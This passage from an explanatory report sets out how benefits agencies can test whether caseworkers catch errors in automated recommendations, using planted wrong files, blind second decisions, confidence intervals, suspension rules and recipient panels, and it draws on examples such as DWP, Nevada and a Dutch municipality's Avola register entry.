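The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 33 to 47 percent. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true catch rate. Halving the interval's width would take 800 files. The formula assumes that the results are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if a handful of caseworkers handle all the files.

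The team should plant correct recommendations as well, because caseworkers who reject everything would catch every error.

| Planted recommendations | Files | Caseworkers changed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 80 | 40% | 33% to 47% |
| Correct | 200 | 4 | 2% | 1% to 5% |

If 5 percent of the software's recommendations are wrong and caseworkers catch 40 percent of those, review reduces total errors only if caseworkers overturn fewer than about 2.1 percent of the correct recommendations. The interval in the second row extends well below and well above that figure, so this test can't show whether review helps or hurts. Testing 2,000 correct files with the same 2 percent result would still leave a range of 1.4 to 2.6 percent, which includes 2.1 percent. An agency whose reviewers introduce about as many errors as they fix may never be able to tell whether review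 helps.

### Tests on real claims

Planted files contain only the errors that somebody thought of. To find others, the agency can take a random sample of real claims and have a second caseworker decide each one from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. A senior colleague settles any disagreement. The sample should include extra refusals and cuts, which do the most harm when they are wrong. Two caseworkers can agree and still be wrong, since the file may lack a letter that the claimant has at home.

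An agency can also test whether the software helps by randomly assigning claims so that caseworkers see the recommendation for some and not for others. In a European Commission experiment with hiring and lending professionals, some participants saw recommendations and others decided without them, according to EDPS. Suppose caseworkers alone get 7 percent of claims wrong, caseworkers with the software get 6 percent wrong, and the software alone gets 5 percent wrong. The software improves the caseworkers' decisions, but their review makes the results less accurate than the software's decisions alone. An agency has to measure all three error rates to find both effects.

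Logs of review times and overrides are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A 40-second review can't have included a telephone call, but a 40-minute one may have included a break. The logs are more useful if they also record whether the caseworker opened documents such as bank statements. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, recommend that senior staff investigate whenever overrides suddenly drop. The software may have improved, or a manager may have told caseworkers to work faster. If caseworkers are also catching a smaller share of planted errors, they have probably stopped checking.

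Comparing groups of claimants takes far more files than measuring an overall rate. Suppose half of the 200 planted errors were in files with foreign-sounding names, and caseworkers caught 35 of those and 45 of the others. The gap of 10 percentage points could be due to chance rather than prejudice, because its 95 percent interval runs from about 4 points in the opposite direction to 24 points. The agency would need around 370 files in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Using the same files under different names would at least ensure that the errors were equally hard to spot in both groups.

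Finally, the agency should contact people it refused. If it tries 200 of them, reaches 120 and finds that 18 were entitled to the benefit, the error rate among those it reached is 15 percent. The other 80 may have moved, lost their phones or given up. If none of them was entitled, the true rate for all 200 is 9 percent, and if all of them were, it is 49 percent. Reporting both limits would give the agency a reason to try harder to reach the rest.

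### Turning results into rules

A test changes little unless the agency decides beforehand what it will do about a bad result.

To set a minimum review time, an agency has to test different times. It can't rely on its logs, because caseworkers spend longer on files in which they have already noticed something odd. It could allow some teams 10 minutes per file and others 20, then swap the allowances halfway through so that a strong team doesn't distort the result. If caseworkers catch 28 of 100 planted errors with the shorter allowance and 52 of 100 with the longer one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The agency can then require managers to plan for an average of 20 minutes per file. A timer on each file would work less well, because caseworkers would sit and wait on the easy ones.

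At the allowed 20 minutes per flag, the 88 reviewers in the earlier staffing example can handle 1,584 flags a day, so the software should send them no more than that. This cap drops by 180 for every ten reviewers the agency loses, which lets the finance department see how many checks a staff cut would eliminate. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want staff numbers to rise with caseloads and automated decisions, and they urge extreme caution about adopting AI without enough people to oversee it in the long term.

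Agencies shouldn't leave claims above the cap waiting. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider deciding in the claimant's favour when they can't provide oversight in time. This is fairly easy for payments already under way but harder for new claims, because SNAP rules, for instance, require states to verify an applicant's income. The agency will also pay some claims it should have stopped, though a cap that keeps the strongest flags for review will limit the loss.

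Whether the tool is suspended can depend on how the rule is worded. Suppose the agency requires caseworkers to catch at least 45 percent of planted errors, and a test produces an interval of 33 to 47 percent. A lenient rule, which suspends the tool only when the whole interval is below 45 percent, lets it continue. A strict rule, which keeps the tool only when the whole interval is above 45 percent, stops it. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which favours the strict rule. That rule also gives officials a reason to plant plenty of files, since a small test produces a wide interval and the tool will probably fail. Under the lenient rule, an agency that wants to keep its software has a reason to test as little as possible.

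The number of errors that get past caseworkers depends on the software's error rate as well as the catch rate. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and caseworkers catch 40 percent of them, 30 errors get through. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, fewer than one gets through on average. A limit on wrongful refusals and cuts per 1,000 decisions, estimated from the blind second decisions, is therefore a better trigger than the catch rate alone.

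To suspend the software, an agency also needs another way to process cases. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to be able to switch efficiently to a process without AI, which an agency can't do if it has already cut its caseworkers to the number the software needs. If switching off the software freezes payments, the agency's caution harms claimants. It would be better to suspend the software's power to hold or reduce payments and keep paying people in the meantime.

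The agency can't run these tests if the vendor controls the system and the data. The contract should let the agency run planted files through the live software, export the logs, learn of updates before they take effect and bring in outside experts who can publish what they find. Confidentiality terms can keep good reviewers away. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help examine it but, EDPS reports, met with non-disclosure agreements and little engagement. About 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

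### Giving benefit recipients a say

Someone has to choose the 45 percent figure, and how many wrongful cuts are acceptable is not a statistical question. Green would leave the approval to the public or an elected body. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want benefit recipients involved well before the approval stage, starting with how the programme works now and whether AI suits the problem. Recipients would then have a say in procurement, testing, the final decision to launch and the monitoring afterwards.

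Recipients know things that a test team doesn't. If software matching records across databases links a recipient to someone else's record, she can tell immediately that it isn't hers. Someone who has waited three hours on the phone can tell a designer that a letter saying "call us with any questions" won't fix many errors.

The report asks for formal powers as well as consultation. A panel that can't approve or reject a tool should at least be able to demand information from the agency and its contractors. It should also have staff to explain technical documents and more than the usual 30 days to study them. The exams regulator had an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Panel members should get fair pay, and the agency shouldn't count it as income when it calculates their benefits, because a SNAP recipient could otherwise lose food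 assistance by serving on the panel.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban base these recommendations on existing research, their own experience and a workshop that included officials and recipients. They acknowledge that little research shows which forms of oversight work in benefits. A panel could easily fill up with people who have time for meetings and like attending them. Planted errors could also show whether the problems a panel raises are ones that caseworkers miss.

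### What an algorithm register leaves out

Many Dutch public bodies list the software they use in public algorithm registers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies one entry in the register of an unnamed municipality. The entry describes Avola, a rules engine that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The municipality states there that Avola only supports the decision and that caseworkers have the final say.

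The researchers worked with eight people: four municipal employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. One of the civil society participants pointed out that the entry couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers might be short of time, or might have to justify each disagreement to quality assurance staff. The study included no caseworkers or claimants, so these are only possibilities, but members of the public can't rule them out by reading the entry.

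The municipality also recorded that it had assessed the system's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but it did not publish the results. De Troya and colleagues obtained the rights assessment and found no evidence of violations. They also found that the municipality had no error figures. When asked how it measured errors, the municipality had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". It could not know this without counting them. The vendor may have tested Avola properly, but an ombudsman couldn't tell from these documents.

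A more useful entry would show, for example, that caseworkers reviewed 12,000 recommendations last year, spent a median of 14 minutes on each, changed 350 and caught 80 of 200 planted errors in the current version. The agency could also publish the planted errors once it stopped using them. Few claimants would read this, but ombudsmen, journalists and lawyers would. De Troya and colleagues recommend involving such people more in designing registers.

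### Agencies that already do part of this

Some agencies already have parts of such a programme. Britain's DWP has a random sample of requests for advances, which is the hardest part of a blind test to arrange. If a second caseworker independently decided some of the same requests, DWP could also learn how often staff wrongly refuse honest people. Amsterdam's pilot included a comparison with the city's own caseworkers.

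Nevada's contract sets an accuracy target for the AI-drafted appeal rulings, but that target doesn't measure how well referees correct the drafts. The state could test this by giving referees deliberately wrong drafts for closed appeals and counting how many they notice. Faulty scores in Allegheny County accidentally created a similar test.

DWP's published assessment, Michigan's figures for its SNAP case reader and the US Department of Veterans Affairs' reported accuracy rate don't show what share of wrong recommendations staff catch. Agencies may measure this without publishing the results. American states could start measuring it at low cost, because SNAP quality control already rechecks a random sample of payments and refusals. If a state also recorded what the software recommended in each sampled case and what the caseworker did with the recommendation, the rechecks would show how many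 of the software's errors caseworkers caught and how many errors they added.
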